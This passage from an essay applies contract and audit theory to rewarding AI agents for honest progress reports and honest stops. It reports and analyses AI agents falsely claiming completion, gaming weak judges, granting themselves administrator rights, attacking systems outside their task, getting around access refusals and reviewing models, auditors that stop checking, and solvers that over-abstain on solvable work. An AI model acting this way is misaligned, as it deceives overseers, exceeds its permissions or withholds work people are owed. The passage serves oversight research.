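So far the owner has set the terms, but in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) the agent does. A startup tells an investor in advance what it will report and when, and the investor can stop funding at any time. The project again has two stages that only the startup can observe, and it is worthless unless finished by an outside deadline, such as the launch of a rival product. The startup wants the funding to last as long as possible.

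What the startup promises depends on how attractive the project is. Suppose each stage takes ten hours on average, funding costs 4 an hour and the outside deadline is 15 hours away:

| Value of the finished project | What the startup promises to report |
|---|---|
| Above 136 | Nothing, because the investor would pay until the deadline anyway |
| 110 to 136 | Completion, but with a delay |
| 91 to 110 | Completion at once, and at an interim deadline, whether it has finished the first stage |
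| Below 91 | Nothing, because even full information would not persuade the investor to start |

The startup prefers to promise that it will tell the investor when the project is complete, because the investor can then stop paying without ending a project that could still succeed. It offers to reveal a missed milestone only if the investor would otherwise refuse to start.

The startup then sets the interim deadline as late as the investor will accept. For a project worth 100, the investor would prefer to stop after 4.0 hours if the first stage is unfinished, but the startup sets the deadline at 8.6 hours. With this deadline, the investor gains nothing on average from funding the project, compared with about 1.2 with the earlier one. Senkov shows that the same pattern holds if the startup receives a share of the profit or both sides discount later payments.

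Green and Taylor's contract also sets a date for reporting progress, but in their model the agent can lie freely, so the owner has to make honest reports at least as rewarding as false ones. Senkov assumes instead that the startup is bound by its reporting plan and that faking evidence would be too costly. An interim deadline copied from Senkov's model would therefore give an agent that can make false reports the same reason to lie as the simple first-stage deadline does.

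### An agent that asks for more compute

Developers could adapt Green and Taylor's contract for an AI agent that requests more computing time because it believes it has made progress. This proposal rests on proofs about their model, not on experiments with AI agents.

The agent repairing the intermittent fault could have 14 hours of guaranteed computing time. If it hasn't finished by then, the software asks whether it has found the cause. If it says yes, it gets a final 15.6 hours. If it says no, it keeps working, but the software may stop it at any moment until it reports that it has found the cause. Only a repair that passes the tests earns a reward, and a later repair earns less. The numbers would have to be recalculated for each kind of task. Software can keep to a secret cut-off time more easily than an owner who can change her mind, provided the developer does not override the software.

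The scheme is useful only if the agent gains something from running without making progress. In the database migration, each attempt reduces the agent's reward, so an agent that doesn't expect to succeed gains nothing from extra time and has no reason to lie to get it. Green and Taylor note that if the agent loses something by working, instead of gaining something by shirking, the owner can get the ideal result without giving up on any project. The agent has a reason to lie if it earns a small reward for every step it remains active, or can spend the computing time on another task that earns a reward.

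A developer may not know how large that gain is, and a severance payment that is too small makes lying profitable. This is a reason to prefer random termination to severance. Under the soft deadline, an agent that intends to idle can expect 15.6 more hours whether it answers "yes" or "no", so it gains nothing by lying, however much it values an idle hour. The developer still needs a rough estimate of φ to set a reward high enough to make the agent work.

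Green and Taylor also assume that the agent knows whether it has made the breakthrough. An AI agent may sincerely but wrongly believe it has found the cause, like the models in Africa and Ting's experiment that overrated their summaries even when their grades did not affect their reward. Incentives for honesty don't correct such a mistake, but in the example it only slightly lowers the chance of finishing if the agent notices quickly. An agent that wrongly answers "yes", realises its mistake at once and keeps working has a 46 percent chance of finishing in the time allowed, compared with 48 percent on probation. An agent that spends that time repairing the wrong part of the program would do much worse.

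If the agent proposes its own schedule for progress reports, Senkov's result gives the developer a reason to move the first report earlier. An agent that gains from continuing to run would propose the latest date the developer is likely to accept.

Researchers could test the scheme by planting faults whose causes they know. They would train one copy of a model with a single deadline, another with a simple first-stage deadline and a third with a soft deadline. Each copy would have to record its current diagnosis at regular intervals, and these records would not affect its reward. Comparing the records with the planted causes and with what each copy reported would help separate false reports from honest mistakes.

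## How much checking does the reward need?

The most reliable checks are often the slowest. In the database migration, comparing the contents of every table takes far longer than counting rows, so a developer may want to run the full comparison on only some episodes. A slower, more reliable check like this is called an audit. How often the developer must audit depends on what an agent gains by lying and what it loses when an audit exposes the lie.

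### The lowest audit rate that deters a false claim

Suppose an agent has not finished its task. It receives S for an honest stop, which nobody audits. If it claims completion instead, the developer audits the claim with probability a, and an audit detects the falsehood with probability d. An undetected false claim earns the completion reward G, while a detected one costs the agent a fine of F. On average, a false claim earns

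G − ad(G + F).

The agent does at least as well by stopping honestly when

a ≥ (G − S)/(d(G + F)).

With G = 1, S = 0.3 and d = 0.8, the developer has to audit 87.5 percent of completion claims if there is no fine, and about 44 percent if the fine is 1. Raising S to 0.6 without a fine brings the rate down to 50 percent. Audits, fines and pay for honest stops can therefore substitute for one another:

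| Fine F | S = 0 | S = 0.3 | S = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | 87.5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 44% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 17.5% | 10% |

The first entry is impossible because audits miss one false claim in five, so lying would raise the agent's expected reward even if the developer audited every claim.

Each substitute has a drawback. A reward of 0.6 for stopping leaves an agent at the start of the migration with little reason to work, since honest work earns it only 0.68 after costs. Fines can hit agents that did nothing wrong. If audits wrongly fail 5 percent of good work, an agent that finished the task loses about 0.04 on average at the lowest sufficient audit rate with S = 0.3. A larger fine doesn't change this average, because it comes with fewer audits, but it concentrates the loss in fewer episodes.

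A developer can also give a larger reward for claims that pass an audit. Suppose an unaudited claim earns 0.25 and one that passes an audit earns 1.75. If the developer audits half the claims, a true claim still earns 1 on average, and a false one earns 0.3, the same as an honest stop. The required audit rate therefore falls from 87.5 to 50 percent without a fine.

The formula assumes that the agent knows its claim is false. An agent that thinks it may have finished has more to gain by claiming completion than one that knows it hasn't. If the developer wants the agent to claim completion only when the probability that it is right is at least q, the required audit rate is the original rate divided by 1 − q. With S = 0.3 and a fine of 1, the developer has to audit 87.5 percent of claims to deter those that are probably false (q = 0.5), twice the 44 percent needed to deter deliberate lies. For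 a threshold of 75 percent, even auditing every claim is not enough unless the fine is at least 2.5.

Rare audits with large fines can also fail because of the training algorithm. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, and its usual form rescales each group's rewards to the same spread. Suppose four of eight attempts end in false claims and four in honest stops that earn 0.3. With a fine of 9, the formula gives an audit rate of 8.75 percent of claims. At that rate, false claims and honest stops earn the same on average, but in about three groups out of four no audit exposes a false claim, so the false claims earn more. In the remaining groups, the rescaling shrinks the fine, so training favours false claims on average across all groups. By the same calculation, training favours honest stops when there is no fine and 87.5 percent of claims are audited. A developer who uses this form of GRPO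 should therefore rely on frequent audits more than on large fines, or turn off the rescaling.

### Which reports to check

Since the 1970s, economists have studied when to check a report, under the name costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers two people who share a risk. One has earnings that the other can't see, and proving them uses up resources. They agree in advance on when to verify his earnings and how much he will pay the other.

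If two unverified reports led to different payments, the person reporting his earnings would always give the one with the lower payment, so all unverified reports must lead to the same payment. He must pay less after a verified report, even including the cost of verification, or he would never ask for verification. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract verifies only low earnings. This resembles a bond, where the firm pays a fixed amount unless it declares bankruptcy, and an insurance policy with a deductible, where the customer files a claim only for a large loss. Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, likewise found that a standard debt contract is the best way to finance a firm in a simple model of borrowing and lending.

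Suppose a business earns between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely, and an audit costs the lender 5. She lends 30 and asks for 40 back. If the owner reports less than 40, she audits him and takes whatever he has earned. On average, she collects 32 and spends 2 on audits, so she gets her 30 back. If she asked for a share of the earnings instead, she would have to audit every report, spending 5 each time, and would need a 70 percent share to recover the same 30.

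She doesn't need to audit every low report either. Suppose the business earns either 100 or 20, and the owner owes her 60 after a good year and 10 after a bad one. After a good year, he keeps 40 if he is honest. If he reports a bad year instead, he keeps 90 unless she audits him, in which case he loses everything. If she audits at least 56 percent of bad-year reports, he does at least as well on average by being honest. Townsend used a two-outcome example to show that random verification can be better than certain verification. He also noted that if the penalty for lying can be severe enough, the rate of verification can fall almost to zero.

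Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, analysed random audits by a principal who wants to collect money from someone whose wealth she can't see. In an efficient scheme, richer people pay more before any audit and are less likely to be audited, and people who are audited receive rebates. The higher reward for claims that pass an audit has a similar effect.

Unlike a borrower, who gains by reporting too little, an AI agent that earns more for completing a task gains by overstating what it has done. The developer should therefore audit mainly claims of completion, although an agent could also falsely report that a task is impossible if the reward for doing so is high enough. All endings that nobody will check must still earn the same reward, and an agent should earn more only for progress that someone might verify.

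The same reasoning gives an audit rate for each number of milestones. Suppose an agent earns 0.25 for every milestone it claims, an audit detects 80 percent of false claims, and the fine is 1. The agent with the most to gain by lying is one that has reached no milestones and would earn 0 for saying so. To deter it, the developer needs these rates:

| Milestones claimed | Reward | Lowest audit rate |
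|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 62.5% |

The rate rises with the progress claimed, the reverse of the pattern for wealth in Border and Sobel's model.

### When faking takes effort

The discussion so far has assumed that a false report costs nothing to make. In *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker studies a case where everyone can see the result but one side can fake it at a cost. For many kinds of faking cost, the best contract that prevents faking pays a constant amount over a range of low results. Above that range, the payment rises by less than one unit for each extra unit of the result. A steeper rise would give more reason to fake.

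If a convincing false claim costs an agent c, the required audit rate becomes

a ≥ (G − S − c)/(d(G + F)).

In the migration, each attempt subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff. If faking a completed copy takes as much effort as 15 attempts, c is 0.3. With S = 0.3, the required checking rate then falls from 87.5 to 50 percent without a fine, and from 44 to 25 percent with a fine of 1. Tests that the agent can't see or edit raise c, which is close to zero when the agent can claim completion in words alone.

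A developer could do without audits if faking cost the agent more than it could gain. The increase in reward for a single milestone would then have to be at least the cost of the honest work and no more than the cost of faking. Honest work costs 0.08 on average in the migration, so this is possible only if faking a milestone costs the agent at least 0.08.

### Who keeps checking when everyone is honest?

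Once audits have made every agent honest, each further audit costs money and finds nothing. A developer who decides after each episode whether to audit would skip it. If agents can predict this, they have a reason to lie again. The lecture notes *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* point out that Townsend's model assumes a commitment to verify, and that the resulting contract is inefficient after the fact. When the owner of the business reports low earnings, the lender already knows he is telling the truth, but she has to pay for the audit anyway.

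*Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement* (Lacker, 1989) drops the assumption of commitment. Two people leave instructions with a costly service that can verify information and enforce payments, and each later decides whether to call on it. When both know all the facts, they never use the service, but its price still limits the agreements they can reach, because a threat to audit is credible only if auditing would be worth the expense.

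Another solution is to hand the decision to someone with different incentives. In *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989), a government gives a manager control over tax audits and pays him by a simple scheme based on publicly observable totals. Welfare is then as high as if the government could fully commit to its audit policy. If the government keeps control and commits only to the same totals, welfare is lower.

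A developer who runs audits with ordinary software can commit to an audit rate by fixing it in the code. Commitment is harder if the auditor is a model that learns from rewards, because its training may teach it to stop checking. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model this as a game between a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to check them. Their game is a version of the inspection game, which economists and arms-control analysts have long used to study checks and violations.

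In the simplest version, the solver gains Ω by misbehaving and loses L if an audit catches it. The auditor earns C for a catch, pays k for each audit and pays a further f if the answer was good. The solver prefers to behave if the audit rate is above Ω/L. The auditor prefers to check if the share of good answers is below

(C − k)/(C + f).

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the solver always behaves, the auditor stops checking, which gives the solver a reason to misbehave and then the auditor a reason to start again. The only equilibrium is mixed: the solver behaves just often enough to make the auditor indifferent, and the auditor checks just often enough to do the same to the solver. Here are three examples with Ω = 0.5, k = 0.1 and f = 0.5:

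| Solver's loss if caught (L) | Auditor's reward for a catch (C) | Good answers | Answers audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 60% | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 60% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 89% | 25% |

Doubling the solver's penalty halves the number of audits but doesn't change the share of good answers, which depends only on the auditor's rewards. Political scientists call this the paradox of penalties. If the auditor committed to an audit rate slightly above 25 percent, the solver in the first row would always give good answers. Without that commitment, only 60 percent of its answers are good.

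People do not follow this theory exactly. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment led to fewer inspections, as predicted, but offenders responded to the punishment more than the theory predicts. Models that learn gradually may not reach the equilibrium either and can cycle around it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the solver honest without constant audits.

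### Training a solver and an auditor together

The experiments tested this idea on programming problems, using copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as solver and auditor. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test that should expose a bug or abstains. Software then runs the official tests and any test from the auditor on the program.

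Training lasted 80 rounds. In each round, the solver trained first and the auditor second, both under one of eight sets of rewards. Some sets, for example, gave a higher reward for abstaining, while others penalized missed bugs more heavily. After each round, a controller measured the results and chose the next set. It scored a correct program that the auditor left alone at 1, a caught error at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an uncaught error at −1.

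Agarwal and colleagues count every wrong program that the solver submits as a hallucination. They measured the rate on 200 held-out tasks, with eight attempts at each:

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone, abstaining earns 0 | 62.2% |
| Solver alone, abstaining earns 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Solver and auditor, rewards of only 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
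| Solver and auditor, default rewards throughout | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Changing rewards cut the rate by 52 percent compared with the default rewards, the best of the main baselines. The run that gave a reward of 0.1 for abstaining had far fewer errors, but only because the solver abstained on 97.5 percent of attempts; it solved 1.5 percent.

This collapse is surprising because abstaining should bring a higher average reward only on tasks where the solver has less than a 10 percent chance of success. Before training, the solver was wrong on 62 percent of attempts. If most of the other attempts succeeded, trying brought an average reward far above the 0.1 for abstaining. A likely explanation is GRPO's rescaling of the rewards. On a task where seven attempts fail and one abstains, the abstention gets the same boost after rescaling as a correct answer among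 seven failures, although its original reward was a tenth as large. The solver could learn to abstain on hard tasks and then do the same on easier ones. Once it abstains on all eight attempts at a task, the rewards are equal and it learns nothing from them. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model might have slowed the collapse, but Agarwal and colleagues trained without it.

Under the default rewards, the auditor gave up, abstaining 99.7 percent of the time midway through training. Agarwal and colleagues explain that it had too little reason to keep checking once correct programs became common, as in the inspection game. That can't be the whole explanation, because the solver was still wrong on about 60 percent of held-out attempts. The default rewards also penalised the auditor by 2 for an invalid test and by 1 for a false alarm, but by nothing for abstaining on a wrong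 program, so an auditor that found bugs hard to expose did better by abstaining.

Once the auditor stopped checking, the solver had no reason to be honest. By default, an uncaught wrong program earned the solver 0.1, the same as abstaining, so it could lose nothing by submitting a program and might gain 1 if the program was right.

The result with changing rewards comes from a single training run, and the controller may have contributed less than it seems. Over the 80 rounds, it chose each set of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were nearly equal. The benefit may have come from varying the rewards rather than from the controller's choices. A run that switched between the eight sets at random would help test this.

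Much of the improvement came from the trained solver abstaining mainly on tasks it would have got wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer those tasks, it failed 86 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent across all held-out tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, it submitted wrong programs on 57 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for the solver trained with rewards of 0 or 1. But it abstained so often on these harder problems that it solved fewer of them, and it did worse than the untrained model on the controller's own scale of values.

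### Letting a cheap check decide

A developer can do fewer audits by running a cheap check first and auditing only when the result justifies it. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, for customers who pay an AI provider by results. The provider may secretly use a cheaper model than the customer wants. The customer sees a cheap signal of quality, decides whether to buy a more accurate evaluation, and pays the provider based on what she learns.

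They calculated the best contract for question answering, using data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The cheap signal was whether the answer had at least 250 characters. For the accurate evaluation, a human compared the answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, which cost $0.30 per comparison. The customer gained $2 from each answer that won.

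Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. She sends short answers for human comparison and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. These payments are enough to make the provider choose GPT-4o. Since only 11 percent of GPT-4o's answers are short, the customer spends about $0.03 per answer on evaluation, compared with $0.30 if she evaluated them all. Her average gain after all payments is $1.00, 14 percent more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt. When Saig and colleagues resampled the prompts, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90 percent of the time, and its advantage was mostly between 1.5 and 21 percent.

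A second study used the success rates of six OpenAI models on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The customer starts with two tests and can pay for eight more. If tests are cheap, she should run the extra ones when the first two both pass. If they are more expensive, she should run them only when both fail, and if they are very expensive, never. So the rule of checking good reports holds here only when tests are cheap.

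Choosing at random whether to inspect can save a little more. In one example by Saig and colleagues, the best contract with a fixed inspection rule costs the customer 6.6 on average. Random inspection lowers this to 6.375 if an inspection can only reduce the provider's pay, and to 6.315 if the customer can't commit to an inspection rate. If she can commit and can promise unlimited pay, she can bring the cost as close to 6 as she likes by inspecting less and less often and paying more and more for a good result. No best contract exists in that case, as with Townsend's severe penalties, because she can always lower the cost further by inspecting a little less.

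These contracts set payments to companies, but a developer can use the same idea in training. Suppose a row count in the migration exposes 60 percent of false claims and never rejects a good copy. With S = 0.3 and no fine, the developer has to run the full comparison on only 31 percent of the claims that pass the row count, instead of 87.5 percent of all claims. If the agent learns to produce the right number of rows without copying the data correctly, the required rate returns to 87.5 percent. The AlpacaEval contract has a similar weakness, since a provider could pad its answers to earn $0.03 without inspection.

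Agarwal and colleagues propose a safeguard in which one model, the auditor, checks the answers of another, the solver, and flags those it thinks are wrong. A more reliable judge, such as a person, then reviews only the flagged answers and a random share of the rest. Neither model can tell in advance which unflagged answers will be reviewed. A mistake found in the random review can count against both models, so the auditor can't avoid penalties by flagging nothing.

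Suppose the auditor flags 70 percent of false claims, and the judge reviews every flagged claim and 10 percent of the rest. The judge then sees 73 percent of all false claims. If it detects 80 percent of those, a fine of 1 is more than enough to deter lying when S = 0.3, though some fine is still needed. If the auditor stopped flagging claims, the judge would see only 10 percent of the false ones, and the fine would have to be at least 7.75.

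Random review also helps the developer notice when the auditor is missing errors, provided she weights the results correctly. Suppose the auditor flags 200 of 1,000 claims, and the judge finds 150 of them false. The judge also reviews a random 80 of the 800 unflagged claims and finds 4 false. Because the judge reviewed only a tenth of the unflagged claims, each of those 4 represents about ten, so the auditor missed about 40 false claims. Adding the 150 gives an estimate of 190 false claims in 1,000, or 19 percent. Without weighting, the estimate would be 55 percent, the share of reviewed claims that were false, which is too high because the judge reviewed every flagged claim but few of the others.

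## What should an honest report of failure earn?

Audits lower the expected reward for a false claim, but they don't reward an agent that can't finish its task for saying so. If an honest stop earns too little, such an agent keeps trying or claims success anyway, and if it earns too much, the agent abandons tasks it could have finished. OpenAI had to deal with the first problem after the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which began during a cybersecurity test.

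### Tasks without an exit

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort on reasoning. The 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through a channel they were not supposed to have. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports that persistence helps a model solve hard problems but gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

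Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of persistence. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, although the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a positive reward. Such behaviour became more common during one training run. OpenAI tries to fix faulty training tasks, but says it is hard to ensure that every task in a large run can be solved as intended. In *What Happened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the company for giving its models no way to earn a reward by reporting a faulty task.

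OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The announcement does not give the size of these rewards.

The company's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was much less likely to overstep its limits when it got stuck. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, at the highest reasoning effort:

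| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a system outside its task to get the answer to a very hard problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a barrier such as an access refusal | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by a second model that reviews risky commands | 5% | 0% |

The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a lower figure of 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the first test, but the same zero for Astra. These tests measure whether an agent stays within its limits, which it can do without reporting that it is stuck. In a simpler test that comes closer to measuring honest reports, the task needed a search tool that wasn't working, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

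We can't tell from the comparison how much the rewards for stopping contributed, because OpenAI also changed the training data and penalised cheating on other tasks. Astra also often considered whether the very hard problems had been made impossible on purpose, so it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute found worse behaviour in its own simulations of difficult cybersecurity tasks. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It also repeatedly made false claims of completion in the long command-line tasks described earlier.

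### When reporting pays better than cheating

A reward for honest reports has to compete with what the agent could earn in other ways. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) works out how large the reward must be. In its model, an agent can work honestly on each task, cheat openly, cheat in a way that a monitor is less likely to catch, or report that the task can't be solved. The required reward depends on cheating only through u, the most that cheating can earn on average after allowing for the chance of being caught.

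The agent believes that the task is unsolvable with probability w. Finishing a task earns 1 and honest work costs e, but if the task turns out to be unsolvable the agent gives up at no cost. Honest work is therefore worth

(1 − w)(1 − e).

A report that the task is unsolvable earns r. The developer checks a share σ of these reports and pays nothing if the task was solvable after all. With probability w the report is right and earns the full r. Otherwise it earns r only if nobody checks it, so its average value is

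r[1 − σ(1 − w)].

The agent prefers reporting to cheating when this is greater than u.

Suppose u = 0.6, e = 0.3 and r = 0.8. Honest work is worth more than 0.6 only if the agent sees less than a 14 percent chance that the task is unsolvable. What it does above that level of doubt depends on how many reports the developer checks:

| Reports checked | Works honestly if its doubt is | Cheats if its doubt is | Reports if its doubt is |
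|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | Never | At any level |
| 20% | Below 7% | Never | Above 7% |
| 29% | Below 14% | Never | Above 14% |
| 50% | Below 14% | 14–50% | Above 50% |
| 100% | Below 14% | 14–75% | Above 75% |

With too few checks, the agent reports solvable tasks as unsolvable. With too many, it starts to cheat, because a check cancels the reward for an honest mistake as well as for a lie. An agent that thinks a task is probably solvable but can't be sure then earns more by cheating than by risking a report. The two problems balance at a rate of about 0.29, which comes from Hochberg's formula

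σ = (r − u)/[r(1 − w₁)],

where w₁ is the 14 percent level of doubt at which honest work and cheating are worth the same.

If r is 0.5, no rate of checking can make honest reporting the better choice, because even a report that is certain to be right earns less than the 0.6 from cheating. In Hochberg's own example, cheating is worth 0.87, so the developer would have to reward reporting an unsolvable task almost as much as solving a solvable one.

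The developer could also set r just above 0.6 and check nothing. The agent would then behave almost exactly as it does with a reward of 0.8 and a checking rate of 29 percent. The higher reward is useful because the developer doesn't know u precisely. If cheating is actually worth 0.65, a reward of 0.61 fails on every task. With a reward of 0.8 and the same checking rate, the agent still reports tasks it thinks are more than 36 percent likely to be unsolvable, and cheats only when it puts that likelihood between 7 and 36 percent.

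Even with the balanced rate, the agent gives up on a task that it thinks has a five in six chance of being solvable, because the report has to earn more than cheating and honest work has to earn more than the report. Reducing the payoff from cheating makes both conditions easier to meet. If that payoff, u, falls to 0.3, the developer can set the reward for a report just over 0.3, and the agent works on any task that it thinks has at least about a 43 percent chance of being solvable. Hochberg therefore recommends first repairing the test or environment that rewards cheating.

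*Breaking Bad* (2026) offers some evidence that language models become more likely to cheat as their prospects worsen. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a task going badly. The pattern strengthens as failed attempts accumulate, and experiments that directly altered it indicated that it drives cheating. This fits Hochberg's prediction that cheating depends on doubt, although a sense that a task is going badly differs from an estimate of whether it is solvable.

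### When to introduce the reward

Hochberg also simulated how an agent might learn to report. He trained a very small neural network, with eight hidden units, to choose among the four actions. Three in ten tasks were unsolvable, and the network received a cue identifying them. Reporting an unsolvable task earned 1, so it should have beaten cheating, which earned 0.87.

In 100 runs, the developer introduced the reward for reports and a penalty for detected cheating at the same time, after the network had learned to cheat. In half of those runs, the network was still cheating on unsolvable tasks 8,000 updates later. With Adam, a widely used training algorithm, it was still cheating in all 50 runs. When the reward for reports was available before the penalty, the network ended up reporting unsolvable tasks in 98 of 100 runs.

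Hochberg suggests that training on solvable tasks also made the network less likely to report unsolvable ones, because it used the same weights for both. On a solvable task, a report earned 0.8 on average and honest work 0.95, so training discouraged reporting. By the time reporting would have raised its reward, the network hardly ever tried it. When Hochberg gave each kind of task its own network, only 4 of 100 runs were still cheating.

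A reward for reports from the start has its own drawback when the agent can't easily tell which tasks are solvable. In another set of runs, Hochberg used the balanced checking rate and added random noise to the cue, which was 0 for a solvable task and 1 for an unsolvable one:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Solvable tasks reported as unsolvable |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 87% |
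| No cue at all | 100% |

Almost no cheating remained in these runs, but the agent abandoned much of the work it could have done. Because cheating was worth 0.87, the threshold was especially low, and the agent reported any task it thought had more than about an 8 percent chance of being unsolvable. The mix of training tasks also matters, because an agent with no cue about which tasks are unsolvable learns only their overall share, which was 30 percent here. A developer who adds many impossible tasks to teach honest stopping could therefore teach the agent to give up on solvable tasks that look similar.

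Hochberg cautions that nobody has tested whether these conditions apply to training language models. His network picks one of four actions, while a language model has to discover that a task is impossible and then write a report. His simulations also subtract the average reward of a batch without rescaling the rewards. The usual form of GRPO does rescale them, so an early reward for stopping could do more harm there than in his simulations. This may have happened to the solver that learned to abstain.

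### The lowest and highest workable reward

In the database migration, an honest stop has to earn the agent more than a false claim could, but less than carrying on could. Audits determine what the agent can earn from a false claim, and the remaining work determines what it can earn by carrying on.

The floor is the average reward for falsely claiming completion. With an audit rate of a, a detection rate of d and a fine of F, it is

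(1 − ad)G − adF.

The ceiling is what the agent can expect from continuing a task that it can finish, which in the migration rises from 0.68 at the start to 0.92 after three milestones. With d = 0.8 and no fine, these are the rewards that discourage both lying and quitting:

| Milestones reached | If the developer audits 50% of claims | If she audits 20% | Lowest audit rate that leaves a workable reward |
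|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60–0.68 | None | 40% |
| 1 | 0.60–0.76 | None | 30% |
| 2 | 0.60–0.84 | Only 0.84 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.60–0.92 | 0.84–0.92 | 10% |

When the developer audits only a fifth of claims, a false claim earns 0.84 on average, which is more than the agent can earn by doing the work at the start of the migration. If an honest stop earns less than 0.84, the agent lies, and if it earns more, the agent quits. No stopping reward prevents both, so the developer has to audit more claims or add a fine. A fine of 1 lowers the average reward for a false claim to 0.68, which equals what the agent can earn by working at the start and is less than what it can earn by working at every later stage.

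The minimum audit rate at each stage is the expected cost of the remaining work divided by d(G + F). The rate is therefore highest at the start, when all the work remains, and long or difficult tasks need more audits. A developer could audit less by giving the agent a shorter task that starts from a partly finished migration.

If she audits half of the claims, a single reward between 0.60 and 0.68 would suit every stage. It would also give the agent no reason to exaggerate how many milestones it has reached. This range assumes that the agent knows it can finish. If there is a one in ten chance that a missing permission makes the last milestone impossible, the agent expects to waste some attempts, and the ceiling at the start falls from 0.68 to about 0.62. The floor depends on the quality of the audits. If they detect 70 percent of false claims instead of 80, it rises from 0.60 to 0.65, which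 is above the lowered ceiling, so no reward works at the start.

### What the reward does to persistence

Rewarding honest stops hardly makes an agent give up sooner, as long as the reward is no more than slightly above what a false claim would earn. An agent that can earn 0.6 from a false claim already has a reason to stop working once it expects less than 0.6 from continuing. Raising the reward for an honest stop from 0 to just over 0.6 therefore changes what the agent reports, with little effect on when it stops.

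The case of the missing permission shows this. With three milestones reached, no reward for stopping and no opportunity to lie, the agent gave up after its seventeenth failure. If it can also make a false claim, it gives up sooner, and the audit rate determines how much sooner:

| Completion claims audited | Average reward for a false claim | When the agent stops working | Possible tasks abandoned |
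|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | After 13 failures | 2% |
| 30% | 0.76 | After 11 failures | 4% |
| 20% | 0.84 | After 8 failures | 10% |
| 10% | 0.92 | Before the first attempt | 100% |

If an honest stop earns less than the false claim, the agent ends these tasks with the false claim. If it earns slightly more, the agent stops at nearly the same point but reports honestly. Raising the reward further makes the agent quit noticeably earlier. For example, with half of the claims audited, a reward of 0.9 for an honest stop would make it quit after three failures and abandon 42 percent of the tasks that are possible to complete.

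The developer should therefore set the reward for an honest stop slightly above the floor, with a margin for her uncertainty about the audits. Auditing more claims lowers the floor, so she can offer a smaller reward for stopping, which keeps the agent working longer. If she audits few claims, the agent finishes less work, even if it never lies.

The developer can offer a higher reward for a report that a task is impossible if she can check it. At the start of the migration, a reward of 0.8 would be above the ceiling of 0.68. But if she checks 15 percent of these reports and gives no reward for the false ones, an agent that knows it can finish expects only 0.68 from lying. Checking is easiest on tasks she has blocked herself, as in ImpasseBench, where a hidden card lists the evidence for each obstacle. She could require the same kind of evidence from the agent, such as the refused edit and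 the owner of the folder, before rewarding the report. An agent that stops without establishing the cause could still earn the lower reward for truthfully saying that the task is unfinished.

### Rewarding the account separately

Another approach is to let the agent finish however it likes, then reward it for an accurate account of what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of this method, which trains a model to report when it has broken its instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* explains that researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-5 and often asked it for a confession after its answer. The confession had to list what the answer was supposed to do, how well it did so, and anything that was unclear. A second model rewarded the confession for being complete and accurate. One test asked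 for a program that took essentially no time to run, which was impossible.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports that in stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it in 4.4 percent of cases. During training, the confessions became more accurate while the main answers became better at fooling a weak judge. Rewarding honest confessions therefore did not stop the model from giving deceptive answers.

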